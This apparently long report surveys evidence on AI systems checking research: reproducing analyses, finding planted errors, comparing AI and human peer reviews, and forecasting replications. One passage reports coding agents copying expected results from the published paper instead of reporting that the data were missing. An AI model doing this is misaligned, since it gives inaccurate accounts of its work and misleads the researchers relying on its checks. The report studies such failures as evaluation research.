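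Only 34% of the new analyses gave an effect within 0.05 standard deviations of the original. For the timetable study, where the effect was 4 marks, this would mean between 3.5 and 4.5 marks. With a tolerance four times as wide (2 to 6 marks), 57% matched. Conclusions matched more often than effect sizes, with 74% of the analyses reaching the same conclusion as the original paper. Another 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found an effect in the opposite direction.

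If one analyst in five disagrees with a paper, it is not obvious whether the paper or the analyst is wrong. A robustness result still reflects expert opinion about which analyses are reasonable, so it is better to treat it as a measure of how much a claim depends on the choice of analysis than as proof that the claim is right or wrong.

### How well can AI rerun an analysis?

Checking results by hand is expensive. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* that reproducing one study costs about $365 on average at ten leading economics journals. In 2024, they tested whether AI could help by randomly assigning 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce results from a published study, find errors in its code and propose two robustness checks. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as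 an assistant, and some were AI-led, meaning that people could not read the paper, code or data themselves and had to rely on ChatGPT's guidance.

| Teams | Reproduced the results | Major errors found, average | Minor errors found, average | Proposed two good robustness checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 human-only | 94% | 1.70 | 1.00 | 88% |
| 35 AI-assisted | 91% | 0.74 | 1.40 | 86% |
| 35 AI-led | 37% | 0.23 | 0.69 | 63% |

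AI assistance made no clear difference to reproduction, but the assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors as the human-only teams (p = 0.006). The organisers had confirmed beforehand that all the results were reproducible, so the papers did not cause the AI-led teams' failures. Participants described overconfident answers, hallucinated reasoning and long debugging loops. The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but later systems are much better at running code.

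In *Evaluating AI Coding Agents in Social Science Reproducibility*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues gave newer systems the data and code from 54 papers and had them answer 221 questions about the results without human help. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, answered 93.4% correctly, and Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, answered 62.1%. Much of the gap came from Codex failing to fix missing software or file paths that worked only on the original author's computer. Both systems did about as well on papers published after their training cutoffs as on older ones, so they were probably not just remembering the answers.

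These scores reflect favourable conditions, because almost all the questions were about results that the team had already reproduced three times by hand. Ten questions had no answer because the necessary data were missing, and both systems identified all ten. But when the systems also received the published paper, Claude Code's score on these questions fell to 63% and Codex's to 90%. They sometimes copied the expected number from the paper instead of reporting that the data were missing.

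Alizadeh and colleagues then told the systems to prefer analyses that came close to the published results. Codex's score fell further, to 60%. Claude Code scored 70%, slightly higher than with the paper alone, so its drop seems to have come from seeing the paper and not from the instruction. These differences are imprecise because there were only ten questions, but they suggest that anyone using an AI system to check a paper should hide the results from it where possible.

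Writing a new analysis is harder than running existing code. Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, had Claude Opus 4.7 write new analyses for 180 SCORE studies. For each study, Claude received the paper, the claim and a dataset, but not the original code, and analysed the data five times. The team averaged the five effects and took the majority conclusion. Eleven studies produced no usable effect size. For 82 of the others, the team could compare Claude's results with those of SCORE's robustness analysts.

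| Agreement with the original paper | Claude, 169 studies | Claude, 82 studies | Human analysts, same 82 studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect within 0.05 standard deviations | 24% | 40% | 28% |
| Effect within 0.20 standard deviations | 50% | 65% | 66% |
| Same conclusion | 80% | 95% | 83% |

GPT-5.5 and the open model GLM-5.1 gave similar results. Claude scored lower on the full set because the original data for some of those studies were not available, and it analysed data from a replication instead, where effects tend to be smaller.

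The table does not show that Claude analysed the data better than people did, because agreeing with an original analysis is a mistake if that analysis was wrong. Every original paper had supported its claim, so a system that answered "supported" each time, without opening the data, would have agreed with all of them. Holtdirk and colleagues also point out that the human analysts were free to choose their own approach, while Claude may have stayed closer to the paper. The effects Claude estimated had a correlation of 0.46 with the original effects but only 0.11 with the human analysts' effects.

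Low cost is the stronger argument for automation. The team capped each run at $5, so five runs cost at most $25. At that price, a journal could check every paper that comes with data and send the discrepancies to a person.

AI agents might eventually carry out some replications too, when suitable new data already exist. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 39 SCORE claims, 20 of which had met the criteria for a successful replication. The agents, built on models such as GPT-4o and GPT-5, could design and run the analyses well but struggled to find new data.

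### What are these labels worth?

Arithmetic errors, such as a mean that is impossible for the stated sample size, are especially useful for grading a judge because no expert needs to confirm them. They also occur naturally, unlike the errors that researchers plant in papers to test reviewers. But many are trivial, and simple software can already find them, so a judge that finds them all has shown little more than careful reading.

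A label such as "contains an error" partly reflects how many numbers a paper reports. In Nuijten and colleagues' data, the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* had the highest share of articles with an inconsistency (57.6%) because its articles report more tests, even though its individual p-values were among the least likely to be wrong.

Papers with reporting errors may replicate less often, since careless reporting may go with careless research. An earlier study also linked reporting errors to authors' unwillingness to share data. A gross inconsistency can mean that a result reported as significant is not, but correcting it often changes the strength of the evidence very little. In the example of t(28) = 1.98, the evidence was weak at the reported p = .04 and is only slightly weaker at the recomputed .058, so a forecaster should barely adjust the probability of replication.

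There is little direct evidence on whether papers that fail such checks replicate less often. The closest evidence comes from SCORE, where reproduction, robustness and replication results were only weakly related. SCORE is too small to settle whether papers with gross inconsistencies replicate less often. If 13% of its 164 replicated papers had a gross inconsistency, as in psychology, that would be about 21 papers, and their replication rate would have to differ from that of the other papers by about 23 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant.

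Gross inconsistencies could not explain most failed replications. About half of SCORE's papers failed to replicate, so even if every paper with a gross inconsistency failed, these papers would make up only about a quarter of the failures.

Removing papers with errors can also make the evidence worse. The Springer Nature Communities team tried this on a meta-analysis of eight studies that tested whether people behave less ethically when their self-control is depleted. Statcheck or GRIM flagged four of the studies. Removing those four raised the average effect from 0.22 to 0.55, because three of them had found an effect in the opposite direction. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, but the larger one is based on half the evidence.

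## Do AI reviewers find errors that human reviewers miss?

AI reviewers find errors that human reviewers miss, but they also overlook problems that people notice. In trials at medical journals, a typical human reviewer caught between a quarter and a third of the major errors planted in a paper. In recent tests, the best AI systems caught about 70% to 80% of planted errors, but those tests used different papers and different kinds of error, so the figures are not directly comparable.

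### How many planted errors do human reviewers find?

In 1998 Godlee and colleagues took a paper that a medical journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who returned a report commented on an average of two weaknesses. One group of reviewers did not know that the paper was part of a study and did about as well as the others, so the low average was probably not due to reviewers making less effort for an experiment.

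Baxt and colleagues published a similar test that year in *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* They wrote up a fictitious drug trial with 10 major errors, and reviewers for an emergency-medicine journal identified about a third of them.

The largest of these trials took place at the *BMJ*. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) altered three published papers about randomised trials so that each contained nine major and five minor errors, then sent them to the same reviewers over several months. In a later analysis, *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) reported that the 607 reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper (29%). The averages for the second and third papers were 2.71 and 3.0.

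Some of the reviewers attended a one-day workshop or received a self-study package before reviewing the second paper. They then found about three major errors each, compared with 2.1 for untrained reviewers. Six months after the training, the advantage was no longer clear.

These counts probably understate what reviewers noticed, because someone who has found enough to reject a paper may stop looking. One reviewer of an altered *BMJ* paper wrote in a letter to Times Higher Education that he had stopped after listing three fatal flaws and offered to look for more if the editors wanted. In the 2004 trial, 76% of untrained reviewers recommended rejecting the second paper, although they had reported only about two of its nine major errors.

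Stopping early can't explain all the misses. The error that reviewers found most often was biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns people to its groups. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection pointed it out, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers. Reviewers who were willing to see the paper published had no reason to leave out such a serious flaw if they had noticed it.

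Journals also use more than one reviewer. If three reviewers each independently found 29% of the errors, together they would find about 64% (1 − 0.71³). The real figure would be lower, because some errors are easier for everyone to see.

Reviewers seem to be no better at finding naturally occurring errors than planted ones. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers found only a fifth of the deficiencies in how papers on real randomised trials reported their methods and results.

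### Human and AI reviews of the same papers

Kim and colleagues compared human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The journals had published the human reviewers' reports, and the authors had posted their manuscripts before review, so the AI systems could review the same version as the human reviewers. Each system wrote up to five criticisms per paper. Scientists from each paper's subfield then rated every criticism and chose the best and worst human review of the paper.

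| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well evidenced |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI systems made more mistakes than the best human reviewers, but their correct criticisms were more often about something important. Only GPT-5.2's lead in the last column is statistically significant.

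The limit of five criticisms probably raised the AI systems' averages, since it encouraged them to leave out minor points. Human reviewers had no limit and raised about nine points each. The scientists gave full marks to 544 criticisms from the best human reviewers, about twice as many as the 259 from GPT-5.2. This may be why they rated GPT-5.2's review overall as at least as good as the best human review in just under half of their assessments (48.6%), despite its higher average.

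Kim and colleagues also checked how often two reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper. A single AI reviewer raised 27.1% of the points in a human reviewer's report, and a second human reviewer raised 25.8%. By this measure, adding an AI reviewer is much like adding a second human reviewer.

About 26% of the AI systems' criticisms matched nothing in any human review. The scientists rated 82% of these new criticisms as correct, and 48% as correct, significant and well evidenced. So about one in eight of all AI criticisms met all three criteria and had been missed by every human reviewer. With about four criticisms per review, that is roughly one for every two papers.

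The human reviewers found even more that the AI systems missed. Together, the three systems raised only 46% of the human reviewers' points, and 59% of those that received full marks. The scientists' comments suggest this was partly because the systems often lacked knowledge of a subfield's conventions, lost track of information spread across long files, or treated minor issues as serious.

Three AI reviewers are also less varied than three people. If every criticism in one review is paired with every criticism in another, 21.0% of the pairs match when both reviewers are AI systems, compared with 3.1% when both are human. (These figures are lower than the 25.8% because most pairs compare unrelated points, even in two reviews that share several criticisms.)

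When two of the scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed on its correctness 86% of the time and on its significance 60% of the time. Much of the agreement on correctness could be chance, because the scientists rated most criticisms as correct.

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, conclude that AI reviews are better than those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that an AI system and former journal editors judged their blind comparisons. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that editors who haven't read a paper closely cannot tell how deep a review goes.

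Comparisons at two journals gave conflicting results. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles at *BMJ Open*, where human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. They also cite a study of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, where two editors preferred the AI reviews on five of seven criteria. A preference for one review is weak evidence that its reviewer found more real errors.

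### Testing AI reviewers on known errors

Early tests used errors found after a paper appeared. SPOT, which Son and colleagues released in 2025, contains 91 such errors from 83 papers. The errors came from papers that their authors had withdrawn and from comments on PubPeer, a website where readers discuss problems in published research. Withdrawal notes are often vague and readers' comments can be mistaken, so people had to check each error, which kept the collection small.

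In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had AI models rewrite passages in machine-learning papers so that one of the paper's key claims no longer held, which produced 713 test cases. In five separate runs, leading models then listed the 10 passages they judged most likely to contain the error. GPT-5 did best, with the error somewhere on its list 39.1% of the time and in its top three passages 19.2% of the time.

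Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers. His first set was so basic that the models caught nearly all of them, so he made the errors harder to find, often by deleting important information. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the harder errors, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. The same model found nothing extra when run three times, but all the systems together caught 93.

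The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the statements about preregistration and about having reported all measures and exclusions. If the systems had missed errors independently, together they would almost certainly have caught all 100. They therefore share a weakness that adding more systems of the same kind may not fix.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning papers, all newer than the models' training data. The errors affected citations, numbers, mathematics or the general argument, and ranged from subtle to blatant. A subtle numerical error might change the second decimal place of a number in the abstract, while a blatant one might make percentages add up to more than 100.

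One of the 12 systems was Skepthical, which the team built. It looks up cited papers, checks equations with algebra software and runs code to check numbers. In astrophysics papers, it caught 47% of the citation errors, and no other system caught more than 27%. Claude Code could also have looked up cited papers, but it never did. In machine learning papers, Skepthical had no such advantage, perhaps because the models' training data already covered that field's literature.

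The table compares the best results. *To Err Is Human (2025)* describes an AI checker for papers about AI. Its developers tested the checker on 90 planted mistakes.

| Test | Planted errors | Best system | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAWS, machine learning | 713 | GPT-5 | 39% |
| *To Err Is Human*, AI papers | 90 | The developers' own checker | 60% |
| Litvak, psychology | 100 | GPT-5.5 | 71% |
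| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | 177 | Skepthical | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | 180 | GPT-5.5 | 81% |

The newer systems score higher, but the errors and scoring also differ. Litvak notes that Chenhao Tan's group at the University of Chicago got a very similar result to his, 71.6%, with papers from eight subject areas.

Instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. Xi and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which GPT-4 struggled to find flaws when asked for a review but did better when told to look for errors. Human reviewers might also find more if journals asked them to search for errors, so the fairest comparison is with AI systems given an equally general request. When Zubeldia and colleagues simply asked for a referee report, GPT-5.5 caught 60% of the astrophysics errors, about twice the detection rate of the *BMJ*'s reviewers. But Gemini 3.1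 Pro caught only 12%, so not every leading model would beat those reviewers even if the papers were equally difficult.

In October 2026, Brian and colleagues compared people and AI directly by having both review the same altered reports of clinical trials. The AI models found more of the methodological errors than people did, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 99%, according to Gomenyuk (2026) in the Russian science magazine *N + 1*. This is the strongest evidence that AI is better than people at finding planted errors. A score so close to 100% may also mean that the errors were fairly easy for current models, as in Litvak's first attempt. Li accepts that AI is good at spotting errors but thinks the test has little in common with ordinary peer review in the life sciences.

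### What planted errors leave out

A reviewer who criticised every sentence would find every planted error, so a detection rate means little without a count of false alarms. GPT-5.5 caught 71 planted errors in Litvak's 10 papers, but it made 512 comments in total. Many of the other comments may describe real problems in the original papers, but nobody has checked. The 11 systems in his main results made 3,641 comments, so an author who combined their reviews would have to sort through about 364 comments per paper.

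Zubeldia and colleagues measured false alarms by running the systems on unaltered papers. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the criticisms were clearly false. Criticisms of mathematics were much less reliable, with 30% false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. AI models judged most of the criticisms, and Skepthical's own mathematics module checked the mathematical ones. That could favour Skepthical, since the module would tend to approve criticisms it had already approved.

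In *To Err Is Human*, people examined 316 possible mistakes that an AI checker had flagged in 60 published papers and confirmed 263 of them (83%). That is more than four real mistakes per paper, all still present after publication. Most were minor, but the human checkers classed 86 as more substantive.

Planted errors may also occur in unrealistic proportions. Litvak spread his evenly across many categories, because nobody knows how common each kind is in real papers. Suppose an AI reviewer catches 90% of calculation errors and 10% of omissions. On a test with equal numbers of each, it would catch 50% of the errors. If 80% of the errors in real papers are omissions and the rest are calculation errors, it would catch only 26% of them.

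Some errors also matter far more than others. If the timetable study gives conflicting student numbers, the authors should correct them, but timetables may still raise marks. If the researcher let keen students choose the timetable group, the main conclusion is in doubt. A simple count treats these errors as equal. FLAWS avoids this problem by using only errors that undermine a key claim. However, the models it tested were older than those in the 2026 tests, so their low scores don't show how well current systems find such errors.

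A person or an AI model has to decide whether a reviewer's comment describes the planted error. In the *BMJ* trials, two people did this independently and agreed closely. The Litvak and Zubeldia studies both relied mainly on AI models, with limited human checks. A lenient model could count a vague comment as a detection even if it would not have helped an author find the mistake.

### Planted errors compared with replication outcomes

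Planting errors in papers costs much less than replicating studies, and researchers know exactly what they changed. They can also use papers published after a model's training cutoff and create hundreds of test cases without collecting new data.

Planting errors in a paper does not change whether its claim is true, so this method tests how well a judge checks the paper's reasoning and reporting, not how well the judge predicts new data.

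The two skills probably overlap most for errors that make a chance result look convincing. Suppose the timetable researcher recorded marks in five subjects and reported only the one with a significant difference. If timetables had no effect and the five results were independent, the chance of finding at least one significant difference would be about 23%, instead of 5%. A true statement that the paper reports every measure would rule this out. Litvak deleted such a statement, and no AI system's review mentioned the omission. AI reviewers may therefore be weakest on some of the omissions that matter most for replication, although many honest papers also lack such a statement.

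No published study seems to have scored peer reviewers' original reports against later replication outcomes, the comparison most needed to show how well reviewers judge whether findings will hold up. *Demanding peer review is associated with higher impact in published science (2026)* comes closest, but it relates reviews to a paper's later impact. It used language models to split the correspondence between reviewers and authors into separate criticisms and score each one on measures such as how strongly the reviewer felt and how much work the revision would take. Four models gave reasonably similar scores.

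Researchers could use the same method to test whether reviewers expressed more doubt about claims that later failed to replicate. They would need the reviewers' reports, which most journals don't publish. They would also see only accepted papers, often after the authors had answered the reviewers' objections, so the results would leave out cases where a reviewer's doubts kept a weak study from being published.

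## What besides good judgment can produce a good score?

A judge can predict replications well because it remembers the outcomes, relies on the original p-value or knows how often such studies replicate. One judge can also beat another because it had more information or because of which papers the organisers chose.

### Remembering the outcome

Journalists, bloggers and researchers have written extensively about famous findings that failed to replicate. A language model trained on that material may have memorized outcomes it is later asked to predict. Suppose a model has memorized the outcomes of 30 claims in a test of 100 and predicts 65% of the others correctly. It would score 75.5%, slightly more than the 73% that prediction markets achieved on the first 103 replications.

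A model can score well by remembering outcomes from its training data, and the best evidence that this matters comes from other kinds of prediction. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compared models' accuracy on general forecasting questions that were settled before and after their training cutoffs. Every model with enough questions to compare was more accurate on the earlier ones, by 5 to 26 percentage points. Some of that gap could be because the earlier questions were easier.

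*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) found almost no gap between GPT-4.1's score on periods it might have seen in training (74.4%) and its score on later ones (72.8%). But the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −5.3 to 8.5 percentage points, and the two sets of questions may also have differed in difficulty, so the result doesn't rule out a moderate effect of memory.

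Comparisons between models with different training cutoffs are also hard to interpret. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) had several models score the contributions of accepted and rejected conference papers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores agreed best with the decisions, and it was the only model whose cutoff fell well after the conference's deadline. The decisions may have been in its training data, but it was also a newer model and may have been better at the task.

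The safest control is to test the judge on outcomes it could not have seen when it made its predictions. In the first two rounds of its competition, the Center for Open Science used results that SCORE had not yet published. Altmejd and colleagues registered their model's predictions before the replications took place.

A weaker control is to use only outcomes published after a model's training cutoff. Developers state these dates, but outsiders usually can't verify them, as *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) points out. Researchers can search the training data of a fully open model, but for commercial models they must rely on tests for memorised text, which can miss some of it. *SoundnessBench* (2026), a test of whether models can tell good research ideas from bad ones, includes a comparison limited to recent conference submissions and models with documented earlier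 cutoffs. It says this reduces the risk of contamination but doesn't eliminate it.

Researchers can also test a model's memory directly. Holtdirk and colleagues gave their AI system the reference for each paper and its main claim, but no data, and asked for the effect size. They flagged a study as possibly memorised if the answer was within 0.05 standard deviations of the published effect, though a lucky guess could also be that close. Their main results were largely unaffected. A similar test for replication predictions would give the model only a paper's title and authors. If it predicts outcomes as well from those as from the full paper, it probably isn't judging the study's methods.

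SCORE is no longer a clean test for new models, because their training data could include the outcomes. Its replication results appeared online on 1 April 2026, and the Center for Open Science has made all the project's data and code public. GPT-6 Astra, for example, has a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026. Researchers can still use SCORE to test older models without web access, but the scores would be weak evidence about current systems. The health behaviour outcomes will have the same problem once the Center releases them.

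### How far the p-value gets

A very low p-value is harder to produce by chance, or by trying several analyses and reporting the best one, than a p-value just under 0.05. It should therefore be a sign that a study will replicate. The Open Science Collaboration found this pattern in the 2015 psychology project:

| Original p-value | Studies | Replicated | Replication rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.001 | 32 | 20 | 63% |
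| 0.001 to 0.02 | 31 | 6 | 19% |
| 0.02 to 0.04 | 23 | 6 | 26% |
| Above 0.04 | 11 | 2 | 18% |

Almost all the useful information is in the first row. Someone who predicted success for p-values below 0.001 and failure for everything else would have been right on 71 of the 97 studies (73%), compared with 64% for predicting failure every time. The p-value rule has an unfair advantage because its threshold was picked after seeing the outcomes.

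The same approach works with a threshold that nobody chose to fit the results. Gordon and colleagues split the 103 claims in the first four forecasting projects at p = 0.005, a threshold that other researchers had already proposed as a stricter standard for significance. About 74% of the claims at or below it replicated, compared with 28% of those above it. Predicting success for the first group and failure for the second would have been right about 73% of the time. The prediction markets, whose traders could read the papers and the replication plans, were also right 73% of the time.

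Trained models don't gain much over this baseline either. Altmejd and colleagues' random forest lost only a little accuracy when it used just the original p-value and effect size. This reduced version was about as accurate as a simpler statistical model that used all the recorded facts.

In SCORE, the p-value was part of the human forecasts from the start. *Estimating credibility of science claims* (Gordon, 2021) reports that Replication Markets set a claim's opening price at 0.80 if its p-value was 0.001 or less, at 0.40 if it was between 0.001 and 0.01, and at 0.30 if it was higher. A market with no trades would therefore have made the same predictions as a simple p-value rule. To see what the traders added, an analyst would need to compare the final prices with the opening ones.

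A judge can fairly use the p-value, since a good reviewer should notice weak evidence. But if it used little else and gave the same low probability to all 65 psychology studies with p-values above 0.001, it could not distinguish the 14 that replicated from the rest.

To control for this, an analyst can score a p-value rule on the same claims and check whether the judge's predictions improve on it. The check can compare claims with similar p-values, or add the judge's probabilities to a model that already contains the p-value. Expert forecasts might pass such a test. Twardy wrote that a simple p-value model did nearly as well as the early markets but made different predictions, which suggests that the traders had information beyond the p-values.

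### Other surface cues

**Sample size** alone would have been a poor guide for a judge in the 2015 project. Larger studies give more precise results, but studies with larger samples replicated slightly less often (a correlation of −0.15, which could be chance). Cognitive psychology studies replicated about twice as often as social psychology studies, even though they typically had fewer than 40 participants, compared with about 75 in the social studies. One reason is that cognitive psychologists often test each person under every condition, so they can detect an effect with fewer people.

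**The type of effect** was a more useful cue. In the same project, 23 of 49 main effects replicated (47%), compared with 8 of 37 interactions (22%). An interaction is easy to recognise from the wording of a claim, so a judge can use this cue without assessing the study's design.

A judge can also score well on some sets of claims just by knowing their **discipline**. Only 14 of the 55 social psychology studies replicated, so predicting failure for all of them would have been right 75% of the time. Replication Index's *Predicting Replication Outcomes* (2021) objects that following this rule would mean discarding an entire literature.

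Much of the difference between social and cognitive psychology probably comes from the kinds of studies they do. In Altmejd and colleagues' data, 44% of the social psychology experiments tested interactions, compared with 27% of the cognitive ones, and the social psychology experiments had smaller original effects. Removing discipline from the model barely changed its accuracy, because the other inputs contained most of the same information. Reporting scores within each discipline would show whether a judge can do more than recognise the field, but these scores are imprecise because there are few outcomes.

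**Prestige** would be the most worrying shortcut, because a judge that relied on it would penalise good work by unknown researchers. The evidence suggests that prestige is a weak predictor of replication. The Open Science Collaboration combined several measures of the original team's experience and expertise into a score, which had a correlation of only −0.07 with replication success. The correlation was −0.11 for the importance of the finding, a measure that included citations, and −0.33 for the original p-value.

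An AI system might still rely on prestige if its training data or the experts it imitates favour well-known authors. Rajtmajer and colleagues warn that machine assessments should be carefully evaluated for potential bias before anyone uses them. Organisers can remove author, university and journal names from the papers. They can also swap the names to see whether the predicted probabilities change, although a model may recognise a famous paper from its text alone.

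### Which papers researchers replicate

Replication projects test a narrow selection of research. Every paper in SCORE reported a positive result. All of them came from well-known journals, so they had almost certainly passed peer review. The project excluded qualitative studies and claims that an effect was absent.

Feasibility narrowed the selection further and raised psychology's share of the papers from 24% to 35%. Most of the change happened when teams chose which studies to take on, which raised psychology's share from 25% of eligible papers to 33% of papers with a replication under way. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* notes that expensive studies could plausibly be more replicable than cheap ones, less replicable or about the same. A judge's score on SCORE therefore applies mainly to studies that volunteers could feasibly repeat.

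The exclusion of rejected papers is especially important when an AI system competes with peer reviewers, because the reviewers have already used their judgment to decide which papers are in the test. Suppose that reviewers' scores have a correlation of 0.5 with how replicable papers are, and that a journal accepts the quarter of submissions with the highest scores. An AI system's scores also have a correlation of 0.5 with replicability, and its mistakes are unrelated to the reviewers'. If all these quantities follow bell curves, the correlations are:

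| Judge | All submissions | Accepted papers only |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviewers | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| AI system | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The two judges are equally good, but the AI looks much better on the published papers. The reviewers gave all of those papers high scores, and the small differences between those scores contain little information. The AI had no part in choosing the papers, so its scores vary almost as much among the published papers as among all the submissions.

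This is an extreme case, because editors don't follow reviewers' scores exactly. The effect would also be smaller if experts other than the original reviewers made the forecasts, as in the prediction markets, though they probably share some of the reviewers' opinions. Even so, an AI could beat reviewers on published papers without being better at reviewing submissions.

A good score on published papers may also not carry over to unreviewed manuscripts because these may contain basic mistakes that peer review would have removed, and a judge's training on published papers would have included few of them. But very weak manuscripts might be easy to recognise, which would make the task easier. The COVID-19 preprints are the closest thing to a test so far, but they provided too few outcomes to settle the question.

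To control for how papers are selected, the organisers can draw a random sample from everything submitted to a journal, collect all the judges' predictions before the editors decide, and replicate some of the rejected papers as well as the accepted ones. If some kinds of study are too expensive to repeat, the organisers should report how many they left out and limit their claims to the rest.

### Who gets to read what

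Judges in different projects have had very different information about the claims:

| Judges | Information about each claim |
|---|---|
| Traders in the first four market projects | The original paper, the replication's power and the plan for the replication |
| SCORE's Replication Markets | The original paper, but no details of any replication |
| SCORE's repliCATS groups | The original paper, and other participants' estimates and reasons |
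| Synthetic Markets | 41 features extracted from the paper |
| Teams in the Center for Open Science competition | Details of the article, the result to be tested, and its effect size and p-value if available |

Even within one project, some claims could come with more information than others. For one claim in the competition, the Center for Open Science supplied an effect size and an exact p-value of 0.006. For another, about how unemployment affects the way people talk about the European Union, it gave no effect size and said only that the p-value was below 0.001. Teams could look up the full papers, so the difference between their scores may partly reflect how much effort they put into finding and reading those papers.

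A little extra information can raise a score substantially. In the Amsterdam study, laypeople who also saw the strength of the evidence were right 8 percentage points more often than those who didn't. Someone who compared the two groups without knowing about the extra information might attribute the higher score to better judgment.

Learning from past replication outcomes can also raise a score. Altmejd and colleagues note that market participants had access to all the facts their model used and could in theory have trained a model themselves. But the model had learned from about 100 recorded outcomes, and few traders are likely to have analysed past replications in the same way.

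The simplest control is to give every judge the same documents and the same examples of past outcomes, but this doesn't guarantee an equal opportunity to use them, because an AI system can read hundreds of past cases in minutes and a person can't. A more informative control is to test both judges twice, first with only the claim and its statistics and then with the full paper. If the AI leads only in the first test, it may be better at interpreting p-values but no better at evaluating research. If its score improves when it sees the methods section, it has probably found something useful there.

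### Learning the usual replication rate

A judge can also score well because it has learned how often claims replicate, and then score badly when that rate changes. In the four projects that Gordon and colleagues pooled, the replication rate ranged from 38% to 62%.

Suppose a judge learns from a set of claims in which 62% replicate. It learns to tell the stronger half of the claims from the weaker half, and gives the stronger half an 82% chance of replicating and the weaker half 42%. These probabilities are exactly right for the first set. In a second set, the judge is just as good at telling the halves apart, but only 38% of the claims replicate.

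| Set | Stronger half: predicted and actual rate | Weaker half: predicted and actual rate | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 82% and 82% | 42% and 42% | 0.71 | 0.196 |
| Second | 82% and 58% | 42% and 18% | 0.71 | 0.253 |

The judge meets the Center for Open Science's target of 0.20 on the first set but does worse on the second than someone who says 50% every time. Each probability in the second set is 24 points too high, which adds 0.24², or about 0.058, to the Brier score. If the judge had known the new rate and lowered every probability by 24 points, it would have scored 0.196 again.

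Smaller changes, such as the one in the third round of the competition, matter much less because the penalty is the square of the error.

Knowing how often studies replicate can also give an AI system an advantage over experts. In the pooled projects, the traders' optimism worsened the markets' Brier score, raising it by about 0.02. A system trained on past outcomes, about half of which were successes, could avoid most of that increase without knowing more than the traders about the individual studies.

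This is a real advantage for someone who wants accurate probabilities, but analysts can easily give it to the experts too by telling them the replication rates of earlier projects before they make their predictions. Analysts can also use past outcomes to correct both judges' calibration in the same way, and report the AUC. Neither method ensures accurate probabilities for a new set of claims with an unfamiliar replication rate, so analysts should also test judges on claims from several projects with different rates.

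## What test would show that an AI judges studies better than experts?

A convincing test would have an AI system and a panel of experts forecast the same few hundred replications before anyone knows the results, under a scoring rule that the AI could fail. This would show which of them forecasts replications better, but it would show less about judgments that are never checked against an outcome, or about how the AI would perform once authors had learned to tailor their papers to it.

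### The protocol

1. The organisers draw papers at random from recent journal submissions, including rejected ones, and choose one claim from each.
2. They register a plan for every possible replication. Holzmeister and colleagues did this for all 41 of their experiments, with feedback from the original authors, before collecting any forecasts.
3. The AI and the experts receive the same papers, replication plans and replication rates from earlier projects. Neither may search the web, where early results could leak.
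4. Each expert states a probability alone. The AI's developers fix the model and its instructions in advance and submit one set of forecasts.
5. The organisers deposit a sealed, dated copy of all the forecasts before the first replication finishes. The replicators don't see it, because they might take less care over a claim that everyone expects to fail.
6. An analyst compares the Brier scores, and also scores a simple p-value rule on the same claims.

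The Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* describes a similar project at the Center. The Center has produced a replication benchmark and is now developing one for robustness. A later phase will test AI systems as peer reviewers, including how well they estimate replicability and how closely they agree with experts.

### Which experts?

| Opponent | Who takes part | What a win for the AI would show |
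|---|---|---|
| Individual reviewers | Specialists a journal would invite, each scored alone | It forecasts better than a typical reviewer |
| Best forecasters | People with the best scores on earlier replications | It forecasts better than unusually skilled individuals |
| Pooled panel | Both groups, with their forecasts averaged | It forecasts better than a group of experts |

The pooled panel is usually the hardest to beat. For Brier scores, the gain from averaging is exact:

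**Score of the average forecast = average individual score − variance of the forecasts**

Suppose three reviewers give the timetable claim a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of replicating. Their individual scores average 0.277 whether or not it replicates, while their average forecast of 50% scores 0.25. An AI that scored 0.26 would do better than the typical reviewer but worse than the average forecast. The AI should mainly be compared with the average forecast, because a journal can already consult several reviewers.

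The panel also needs specialists, which earlier studies often lacked. Traders in Holzmeister and colleagues' market rated their knowledge of the replicated studies' topics at 2.3 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7. The organisers should choose the best forecasters by their past scores, not by their results on the new claims.

### What would count against the AI?

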